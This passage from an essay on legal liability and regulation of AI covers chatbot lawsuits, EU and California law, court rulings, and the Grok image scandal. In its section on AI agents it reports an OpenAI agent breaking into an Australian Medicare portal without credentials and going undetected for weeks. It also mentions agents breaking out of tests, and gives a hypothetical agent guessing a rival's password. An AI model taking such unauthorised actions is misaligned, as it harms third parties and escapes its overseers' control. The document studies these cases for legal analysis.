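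They are right about the danger, because a state that could treat any sentence as a defective part could punish a chatbot's answers about abortion or vaccines by calling them unsafe. But the danger is much smaller for some of the features in these suits, such as an age check or a button for reporting problems, which do not stop an adult from reading about any idea.

The hard cases are features that consist of words. Snap could remove its filter without altering anyone's posts, but OpenAI cannot make ChatGPT less flattering without changing what it writes, so Conway's division between the app and the ideas in it does not settle such cases. One possible answer is to distinguish a general message from words addressed to a particular person in danger. A philosopher may defend suicide in print, but in 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter,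 who had urged her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence.

A company that calls its chatbot's output its own expression also gives up much of the neutrality argument, because it is saying that the output reflects its values and choices. Character Technologies avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive the output. That argument fits better with the claim that a chatbot is a mere tool, but it is harder to make on behalf of people who object to what they received.

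### Benefits to everyone else

OpenAI can fairly say that ChatGPT helps far more people than it hurts, including some who are lonely or suicidal and have nobody else to talk to late at night. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of its users had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. A court that considered only the deaths would overlook anyone in that group whom the chatbot persuaded to call a friend or a doctor.

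However, the risk-utility test compares the design OpenAI chose with a safer one that would have kept most of the benefits. For example, a version of ChatGPT that didn't flatter users could still help with homework. The test does not weigh whether the world is better off with ChatGPT than without it.

The safer design has drawbacks too. In an invented example, a chatbot has one million users, 1,500 of whom are in danger, and a detector that recognises 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people in danger and 9,985 who are not, such as students writing about *Hamlet*. If the safeguard only displays a helpline number, those 9,985 people lose a few seconds. If it ends the conversation or calls the police, the harm to them is much greater, and some of the 1,350 may stop confiding in anyone. Because the harm depends on what the safeguard does, a plaintiff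 has to describe the alternative design precisely, and it isn't enough to argue that OpenAI should have done something.

### Europe's rules for software

The European Union has legislated on some questions that American judges are still considering. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, makes software a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, so a company could not avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for any defects the software causes in it.

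Under the directive, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectation test. Judges have to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold.

The old law suited products that do not change after they leave the factory. A maker could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from something still under the maker's control, such as an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. Under the new directive, such an update could itself count as a defect.

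Victims will also find it easier to prove their cases. If they show that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. This matters for AI models because nobody can find a defect by reading a model's weights.

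The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and to data not used for work. It does not cover discrimination or invasion of privacy as such. A company cannot use its terms of use to exclude liability. The victim's own fault can reduce the compensation or rule it out, but a third person's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the company owes the victim. The directive therefore rejects the responsibility claim for defective products, although someone still has to prove the defect.

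The directive also leaves a version of Conway's problem unsolved, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the company would say that it was only information, and the user would say that it came from defective software. The user seems to have the better argument, because a software fault would produce bad advice repeatedly, but the directive does not confirm this.

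The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so claims about earlier ones remain under the 1985 law. They also depend on national legislation, which member states must have in place by the same date. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 and sent it to parliament. If a country misses the deadline, a victim cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

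## AI agents as tools, products or representatives

The neutrality argument depends on a person having chosen to do harm. The man with the knife chose to stab, and in the chatbot lawsuits OpenAI can at least cite what a user typed. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, so it may do harm that no person chose. It may reach the goal by a step that the person who set the goal never asked for, would have forbidden, and hears about only later.

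### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password, and obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

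The agent ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally, without the safeguards on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach. Its security staff found it while reviewing billions of old runs, which they had started doing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Almost a month later, on 10 September, the company emailed an inbox where Services Australia, which runs the portal, receives security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

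OpenAI was the only party that could answer for the breach, and it apologised. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", and that this should not have happened (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). According to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026), Kwon promised immediate notice of future breaches and more monitoring during training, and supported a law that would require companies to report such breaches.

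Some Australians wanted more than an apology from OpenAI. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said Australia should prosecute the company, which could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University thought it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, because such models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". McKay has a point, since a company that rewards an agent for persisting when a search fails can't be very surprised if it also persists when a server refuses it access. But that doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI expected this agent to break into this portal.

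OpenAI has confirmed that its agents reached data on at least five Australian government websites, and in October it was still checking runs going back to November 2025. It is unclear whether anyone at the company could have seen the breach as it happened. It is also unclear whether OpenAI committed a crime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The government was still considering the question when Kwon testified.

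### Three ways to describe an agent

OpenAI had built the agent, deployed it and set its task. Usually different people do these things. Suppose a florist asks an AI agent to find out what rival shops charge for weddings. A bookkeeping company supplies the agent for a monthly fee, using a model from a large AI developer. One rival keeps its prices private, so the agent guesses the password to that shop's accounts and copies them.

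If the agent is the florist's tool, then the florist has broken into the accounts, just as she would have broken into the shop with a crowbar. That description is fair if she told the agent to get the prices by any means, but poor if she expected it to read some websites, because the agent, unlike a crowbar, can choose what to break into.

If the agent is a product, the rival can challenge its design as defective under the tests courts apply to heaters and apps. The developer would then be responsible for a model that guesses passwords when it fails to find a price, and the bookkeeping company might be responsible for giving that model too much freedom. Treating the agent as a product suits a fault that would appear with any customer.

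The agent might also be a representative, acting on behalf of a person or company that lawyers call the principal. A principal is generally responsible for what a representative does in the course of the job, including things the principal never ordered. If a florist's human assistant had guessed the password to bring back the prices, the florist might well have to pay. It is harder to say who the principal is when the representative is software. The florist gave the agent its task, but the bookkeeping company decided what the agent could do without permission and can switch it off.

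An AI agent can fit more than one of these descriptions at once. When a delivery van hits a cyclist, the van is the driver's tool and the manufacturer's product, and the driver is the employer's representative. The cyclist may have a claim against the driver, the manufacturer and the employer, depending on whether the driver was careless and whether the brakes worked. Calling an agent a tool therefore doesn't rule out that it is also a badly designed product.

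### Two excuses that contradict each other

The developer of the florist's agent could say that the agent is only a tool, which puts the blame on the florist. The developer could also say that the agent acted on its own, which puts the blame on a program that owns nothing and can't be punished. These excuses are incompatible, since a mere tool doesn't act on its own, but either would protect the developer. A company could use the first when a customer gave a bad instruction and the second when nobody did.

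Kwon's testimony included remarks that could be used for both. He said the models had done things nobody directed them to do. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him as also saying that agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here". Kwon was apologising and didn't offer either remark as an excuse. But "used" is an odd word for the breach, because no person was using the agent to get into the portal.

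Agents make the second excuse newly plausible. In August 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* wrote that nobody could yet say who was liable when no human had told an agent to do it. That uncertainty resembles the responsibility gap that Sparrow described in autonomous weapons, but it is narrower than it looks, because people decided to let the agent choose its own steps, gave it internet access and left it unsupervised. They can answer for those decisions even if they can't predict the agent's next step.

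### California bars one of the excuses

Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to the system's developer and to businesses that modify or use it, such as a bookkeeping company or a florist.

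The law was a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 316* (2025), records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. Under the final text, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, and victims still have to prove everything they had to prove before.

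If the florist's rival sued in California, the developer could therefore argue that the rival had lost no money, that the bookkeeping company had removed a setting that made the agent ask before logging in anywhere, or that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to guess passwords. The last argument is close to the one the law forbids, since both start from the fact that the agent did something nobody told it to do, but it is allowed because it concerns what people could have known. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have expected another break-in.

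Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law bars a developer from blaming the agent, but it allows evidence of other people's fault, so the developer can still argue that the agent is a neutral tool and that the florist is to blame.

### When a system speaks for a company

The Senate committee's main example of the barred defence was a dispute over an Air Canada ticket. In 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not asked for it before flying, as its policy required, and pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the policy. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including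 fees.

In the Air Canada chatbot decision, tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", which he called a remarkable submission. Press reports often attribute the phrase to Air Canada itself. Rivers rejected the argument without relying on a theory of AI agents. He thought the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. The decision treats the chatbot more as inaccurate published information than as an employee representing the airline, and it does not bind other courts.

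Google lost a similar argument about its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026), an overview had said that a German publishing house ran subscription scams under changing names. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court held Google directly liable (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the overviews as Google's own content, so Google could not use the protections that European law gives to search engines and to companies that host other people's material.

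PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the Munich court's reasons for its ruling against Google. The overviews were in their own words, they contained claims that were in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would have left the victims with no remedy. The third ground is a reason to want somebody to be liable, but it doesn't show that the statements were Google's. The second is much stronger evidence that they were, because if no website had called a publisher a fraud, the accusation first appeared in Google's summary.

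Google had argued that readers could check the links and knew better than to trust AI blindly. DW reports that the judges rejected this because the overview could be understood by itself and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. They ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, and each violation could cost it up to €250,000. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's response that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. This version of the neutrality argument works for an accurate summary of a false article but not for an accusation that no article contains. The judgment is an interim injunction from a regional court, and other judges may disagree with it.

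In both cases a company had published words under its own name, so they were easy to attribute. Neither ruling decides who is responsible when an agent logs in, buys something or breaks into a system.

### A shopping agent at Amazon's door

The main American case about an AI agent's actions, rather than its statements, is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things at the customer's request. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law.

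On 9 March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if it had the customer's. On 4 August, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit threw out that order. It held that a customer who sends the Assistant to Amazon is the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that the court reached the same conclusion under Californian law and sent the case back for further proceedings.

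Here the tool description helped the developer without hurting the user. Amazon's customers may enter their own accounts, so on that description nobody had broken in. NSO had made a similar argument about Pegasus, that its clients, not the company, had obtained the information, but the phones' owners had not let those clients in. The description would be much harsher on the florist. If the user accesses whatever her agent accesses, the florist entered her rival's accounts, even though she didn't know the agent would do it.

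*9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". It sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around Amazon's site. The court's account shows that the Assistant isn't a separate actor, but it also shows that Perplexity takes part in every purchase, which the maker of an ordinary browser does not. An agent that worked for a whole day on a vague request would depend even less on its user and just as much on the company's servers.

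The judges confined the ruling to the facts before them and declined to set broader principles about AI agents or about liability under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. A developer that cites the case to show that its agents are legally mere tools therefore claims more than the court decided.

### Treating an agent like an employee

*AI and Liability* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, proposes that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company's human representative signs a contract, it binds the company. If a hired writer libels someone in the company's publication, the company is liable. Schneier and Sanders think the same should hold when software does the work. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace lawyers and doctors with AI even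 where the AI was worse, because it would be cheaper and would excuse them from paying for mistakes.

They use Google's AI overviews to illustrate the scale of the problem. They calculate that if 10% of overviews contain errors, Google produces about 16,000 faulty overviews every second, based on five trillion searches a year. The true number must be lower, because many searches don't produce an overview. Most of the errors are harmless, as they say, but some are not. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because an overview falsely identified him as a sex offender.

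The proposal would hold a company liable even if the company had been careful, and lawyers who think in terms of negligence may object. In negligence law, people generally pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. Employers are an exception and pay for their employees' wrongs even if they hired and supervised them well. But the employee must have done something wrong, usually by being careless, and software has no legal duty to be careful. A court would have to ask what a careful human would have done in the agent's place. That is easy to answer when an agent breaks into a server, but hard when it does something no human could, such as comparing a million contracts overnight.

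Other critics would say that the proposal requires too little of companies. Some scholars favour strict liability, which makes whoever creates a danger pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Companies that blast rock with dynamite are liable in this way. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should apply the same rule to training and deploying advanced AI. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents will hurt outsiders.

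Suppose a company runs agents for thousands of customers and takes every ordinary precaution, but its agents still break into two businesses a year and do $100,000 of damage to each. The company could prevent this only by paying people $1 million a year to watch every run. Under negligence law it would probably owe nothing, since few courts would require it to spend $1 million to prevent $200,000 of harm, and the two businesses would bear their own losses. Under Schneier and Sanders's proposal it would pay the $200,000, because a human employee who broke in would have committed a wrong. It would also pay under strict liability. Under either of these rules it still wouldn't hire the watchers, but the price of its service would include the cost of the damage, and customers with trivial tasks might decide an agent wasn't worth it.

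The proposal and strict liability give different results when the agent does nothing that would be wrong for a human. Suppose one of the company's agents controls the cooling in a warehouse and relies on a faulty thermometer that it has no reason to doubt, and a customer's vaccines spoil. A careful human would have made the same mistake, so the company would owe nothing under the proposal, which seems reasonable. Strict liability would make the company pay. That rule is easier to defend for experiments like OpenAI's, in which a developer runs a powerful model with few safeguards and the outsiders who might be hurt get nothing in return.

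The proposal is most convincing when a business puts an agent in a job that an employee used to do, as Air Canada did. It is less clear for agents that ordinary people use. Schneier and Sanders mention a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that shop for people, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility when one buys something its owner doesn't want. Their rule works sensibly if Visa is the deployer, but if the owner is, a person has to pay for the behaviour of software that they can neither inspect nor retrain. It seems fair for an employer to pay for what an assistant does partly because the employer can instruct, supervise and dismiss the assistant. The bookkeeping company and the developer have most of that control over the florist's agent, so they should bear most of the cost, unless the florist told the agent to ignore the usual limits.

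### Paying for what a machine does

Deciding who should pay for harm caused by an AI agent doesn't require deciding whether the agent is a moral agent, meaning something that can deserve blame. A restaurant pays when its waiter carelessly scalds a customer, and in many places a dog's owner pays when the dog bites a stranger, though only the waiter is a moral agent. In both cases, liability depends on a person or company's connection to the harm, such as control over what caused it or profit from the activity. Even if AI agents could deserve blame, their deployers might still have to pay, as the restaurant does. If AI agents can't deserve blame, that wouldn't make them neutral tools, because a model can have preferences from its training without being answerable for them.

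Criminal law is less flexible, because most serious crimes require knowledge or intent. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit" for offences such as unauthorised access to restricted data. An agent has no legal personality, so in law it can't know or intend anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI itself had the required state of mind, which Hattie expects to be very difficult if the agent did something the company neither directed nor foresaw.

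Australia's federal Criminal Code treats the acts of a company's "employee, agent or officer" as the company's own, but its drafters were thinking of human agents. The code also lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor using this provision would investigate what OpenAI's staff knew about earlier break-ins, and who decided to leave a model with few safeguards connected to the internet.

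## Rules on uses and rules on tools

A prosecution over the Medicare breach would come after the damage. Legislators can also act beforehand, by making rules about AI systems themselves. The regulatory claim is that they shouldn't. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The harm people do with a tool comes from particular uses of it.
2. The authorities can find and stop those uses directly.
3. Rules on the tool also burden people who use it well.

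All three are roughly true of kitchen knives. Leaded petrol shows how the argument can fail even when the harm comes from use. Millions of drivers burned it, and the lead in their exhaust damaged children's brains, but no single driver added enough to be worth prosecuting. Governments ended the harm by restricting what refineries could sell.

Policing users directly also works badly when they are anonymous or live abroad, and it comes too late when the harm can't be undone, for example once an intimate picture has been saved on many phones.

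Rules on tools often do burden innocent people, but so does enforcing rules on uses, as searching everyone's conversations for violent plans would. A chatbot that refuses to help plan an attack requires much less surveillance. Instead of banning a tool, a rule could also require a safety feature, such as the switch that turns off a microwave oven when its door opens.

Existing law restricts some tools but not others. American federal law bars civilians from owning machine guns made after May 1986, although most people who fire one at a shooting range hurt nobody. A machine gun greatly increases the harm one person can do, and few people need one for any other purpose. Britain lets any adult buy a kitchen knife but has banned the sale of flick knives since 1959. In both countries, legislators seem to have weighed the harm a tool adds against the good uses a ban would prevent.

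### Motors and blenders

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, is a leading advocate of regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he distinguished "regulating applications (which we need) vs. regulating the technology (which is ill-advised)". His example is the electric motor, a technology whose applications include blenders and electric cars. Regulators can work out what makes a blender dangerous, but they can't do that for a motor that might go into anything. Ng wrote that it "makes sense to regulate medical devices, biological products, and weapons", but not motors.

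Ng particularly objected to rules based on how much computing a developer uses to train a model. He compared this measure to horsepower and argued that a small motor can run equipment in a bioweapons laboratory as well as a large one can. He is right that power is a crude measure of danger, but legislators still use it where it predicts harm well enough. European countries, for example, limit new motorcyclists to less powerful machines. Ng could accept that rule because it covers motorcycles, which are an application of motors.

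A general chatbot is harder to place in Ng's scheme. He says that a model becomes an application when engineers use it to build software for a particular purpose, but a chatbot like Grok has millions of users and no particular purpose. He does want to regulate such products, with stricter rules for companies that reach more people, and gives a generative AI company with 100 million users as an example of greater risk. But some of a chatbot's safeguards are in the model's weights, so a strict rule on the chatbot may require its developer to retrain the model. In that case, the line between application and technology protects the model from regulation much less than it protects a motor.

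Ng's position also depends on how dangerous he thinks AI is. To illustrate the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century, he multiplied three guesses, 0.1%, 1% and 1%, and got one in ten million. He called his assumptions debatable. Someone whose guesses were each ten times higher would get one in ten thousand, and might want rules on models while still agreeing with what he says about motors.

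### Purposes and general models in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, combines rules on uses with rules on tools. It bans certain practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. It also regulates "high-risk" systems, whose developers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk areas.

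Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act takes from the developer's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A program that sorts documents is high-risk if its maker sells it to employers for ranking job applicants, but not if the maker sells it to libraries for cataloguing. If an employer adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer takes over the developer's duties. The original developer must then supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be made high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces this rule as legislators amended it in 2026. A written restriction therefore protects the chatbot's developer more than the warning label protected the heater's maker.

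The Act treats general-purpose models differently, placing duties on their developers whatever people use the models for. Developers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

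So the Act is consistent with much of the regulatory claim for specialised systems, but not for general models, whose intended purpose is a poor guide to what people will do with them. Enforcement of the duties on general models began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and unfinished arrangements in member states, so it doesn't show that legislators had turned against regulating uses.

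### How X and xAI answered for Grok

The scandal over Grok's images tested whether the authorities could rely on punishing users. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexually explicit images, Eunews reports. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) dates them to between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, which works out at roughly 250,000 a day. It says that about 23,000 of the images probably showed children.

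If 100,000 people each made 30 of these images and the police could prosecute 5,000 people a year, the cases would take 20 years. A safeguard that blocked 90% of the requests would have stopped 2.7 million images in under two weeks. Some users would have turned to other software, so the real reduction would be smaller, but the safeguard would still have acted before the images existed.

On 3 January, X's safety team repeated Musk's warning to users who made illegal content. The team also promised to remove such content, suspend accounts and work with the police, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). In the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), a legal scholar summarised the response as "Blame the platform's users, not us" and said it was unclear whether X had acted against any users.

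Officials did not blame only users. "This is not spicy. This is illegal," said Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman (Fortune, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into material that "xAI has produced and posted online" (quoted by DW), describing the company as the maker of the images. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether X had met its own duties under the Online Safety Act. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

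According to Deepfake Watch, xAI restricted the feature to paying customers on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January. Charging for the feature probably made users easier to identify, but it did not make the feature less capable. The technical limits changed what the product would do. But X said it would block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Matthews, 2026), and a researcher at AI Forensics could still make such pictures on Grok's separate website. Ofcom welcomed the changes but kept its investigation open.

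On 14 January, Musk also wrote that Grok refuses illegal requests and acts only on users' prompts. According to Lawfare, he said that if "adversarial hacking" produced something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". This undermines the comparison with a pen, because a bug is a fault in the product and Musk was accepting that xAI should repair it.

xAI later sued a Grok user over child sexual abuse material, according to The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM*. People who make such images deserve to face the consequences. But a proposed class action by girls against X and xAI illustrates the limits of relying on that. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports the allegation that one man used Grok to make 7,000 sexual images of his stepdaughter from a single photograph, and that Grok did not flag what he was doing. If that is true, the police found him after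 thousands of images, whereas an automatic check on the output might have stopped him at the first.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

In January 2026, members of the European Parliament called for a ban on nudification apps, which make clothed people in photographs look naked. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, argued against relying only on policing how the apps are used. In a statement quoted by Sumsub (2026), she said that police investigation "after the damage is done is not enough to prevent crimes" on this scale.

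Eunews links Parliament's campaign for the ban to the Grok controversy. Michael McNamara, who co-led Parliament's work on the law, gave Euronews (2026) a more general reason, a perceived "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. The law's preamble refers to the "widespread use" of nudification systems but does not name Grok.

The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus and has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Before Parliament's vote in June, Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said the ban was about "the intended purpose, the way you use the systems, not the technology itself" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*). That remark describes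 only part of the final text.

A company breaks the law if it markets a system intended to make the banned material. It also breaks the law if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design and the company has not installed adequate safeguards. The company's intentions don't matter in this second case. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material.

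An app advertised for undressing people therefore violates the ban because of its purpose. An image editor that will undress anyone on request, as Grok did in early January, violates it because it lacks safeguards, even if the company's terms forbid such pictures. The company cannot defend itself by saying that users wrote the prompts, because its safeguards must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse. But an advertising agency that uses the same editor to design shoe posters does not violate the ban, even if the editor produces a nude by accident.

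The ban has little effect on private users. Soares writes that the agreement would bar users from intentionally making such images. But the AI Act, in the text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts people acting in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from deployers' duties. A man who makes a nude image from a colleague's photograph at home, for his own use, would probably be liable only under other laws, if at all. Whether the ban applies depends mainly on what the company intended and whether it took precautions.

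Those precautions could include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and pictures. The law sets no exact standard for how well they must work. Its main text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble also accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If people made 250,000 such requests a day, a filter that stopped 99% of them would still let 2,500 through. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

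The safeguards rule applies when people can make the material "without requiring significant technical modification". Retraining an open model on thousands of nude photographs is probably a significant modification. It is less clear whether downloading a ready-made adaptation and adding it to the model in a minute also counts.

The ban makes several concessions to the regulatory claim. Its preamble says the ban should not stop developers from building systems that can make or alter images. Companies may even offer systems for making intimate pictures if they can reliably collect and prove the consent of the people shown. *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, calls for a broader ban on AI that *can* be used to make sexual deepfakes, including general-purpose software such as face-swapping apps. That rule would cover many ordinary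 image editors, so the objection about burdening good uses would be strong against it, but the objection is much weaker against a duty to install safeguards.

The ban also does not cover some of what happened on X. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so a company could let users put strangers in bikinis without breaking the ban. X's own limits in January covered bikinis, at least where the law prohibited such pictures.

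Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Soares reported in June that only eight member states had named an authority to enforce the Act. The digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong process, and that companies can still export AI systems banned within the EU.

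Britain has made its own rule on the tool. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on new offences of making or supplying nudification tools. The EU ban, by contrast, does not cover making a system that nobody markets or uses.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

While the nudification ban concerns one well-known kind of harm, California's legislators tried to prevent disasters that had not yet happened. In August 2024 they passed SB 1047 with support from both parties (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut down models under their control. In extreme cases, the state's attorney general could have sued them. Marcus, in *The misguided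 backlash against California's SB-1047*, says people take this power for granted in industries such as cars and medicine.

SB 1047 conflicted with the regulatory claim for the largest models, because its duties would have applied before anyone misused a model. It also conflicted with the responsibility claim, since a developer could have been held responsible for a disaster that someone else caused with its model. But it did not cover smaller models, and it focused on a short list of extreme harms.

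Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was deployed in high-risk settings or used for critical decisions.

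These reasons support different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, the state should test what models can do and perhaps regulate more of them. If the danger depends on where people deploy a model, the state should regulate uses. The argument about deployment works for a system that diagnoses patients, but not for a person at home who asks a general chatbot how to make a virus more contagious, because nothing about that setting would look high-risk beforehand.

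Newsom's argument about deployment resembles Ng's, and Ng had publicly opposed the bill. But Newsom does not cite Ng or call AI neutral in his message, so the resemblance does not show that Ng influenced him. Newsom also rejected waiting for harmful uses and punishing them afterwards. He wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," and said that developers must adopt safety protocols.

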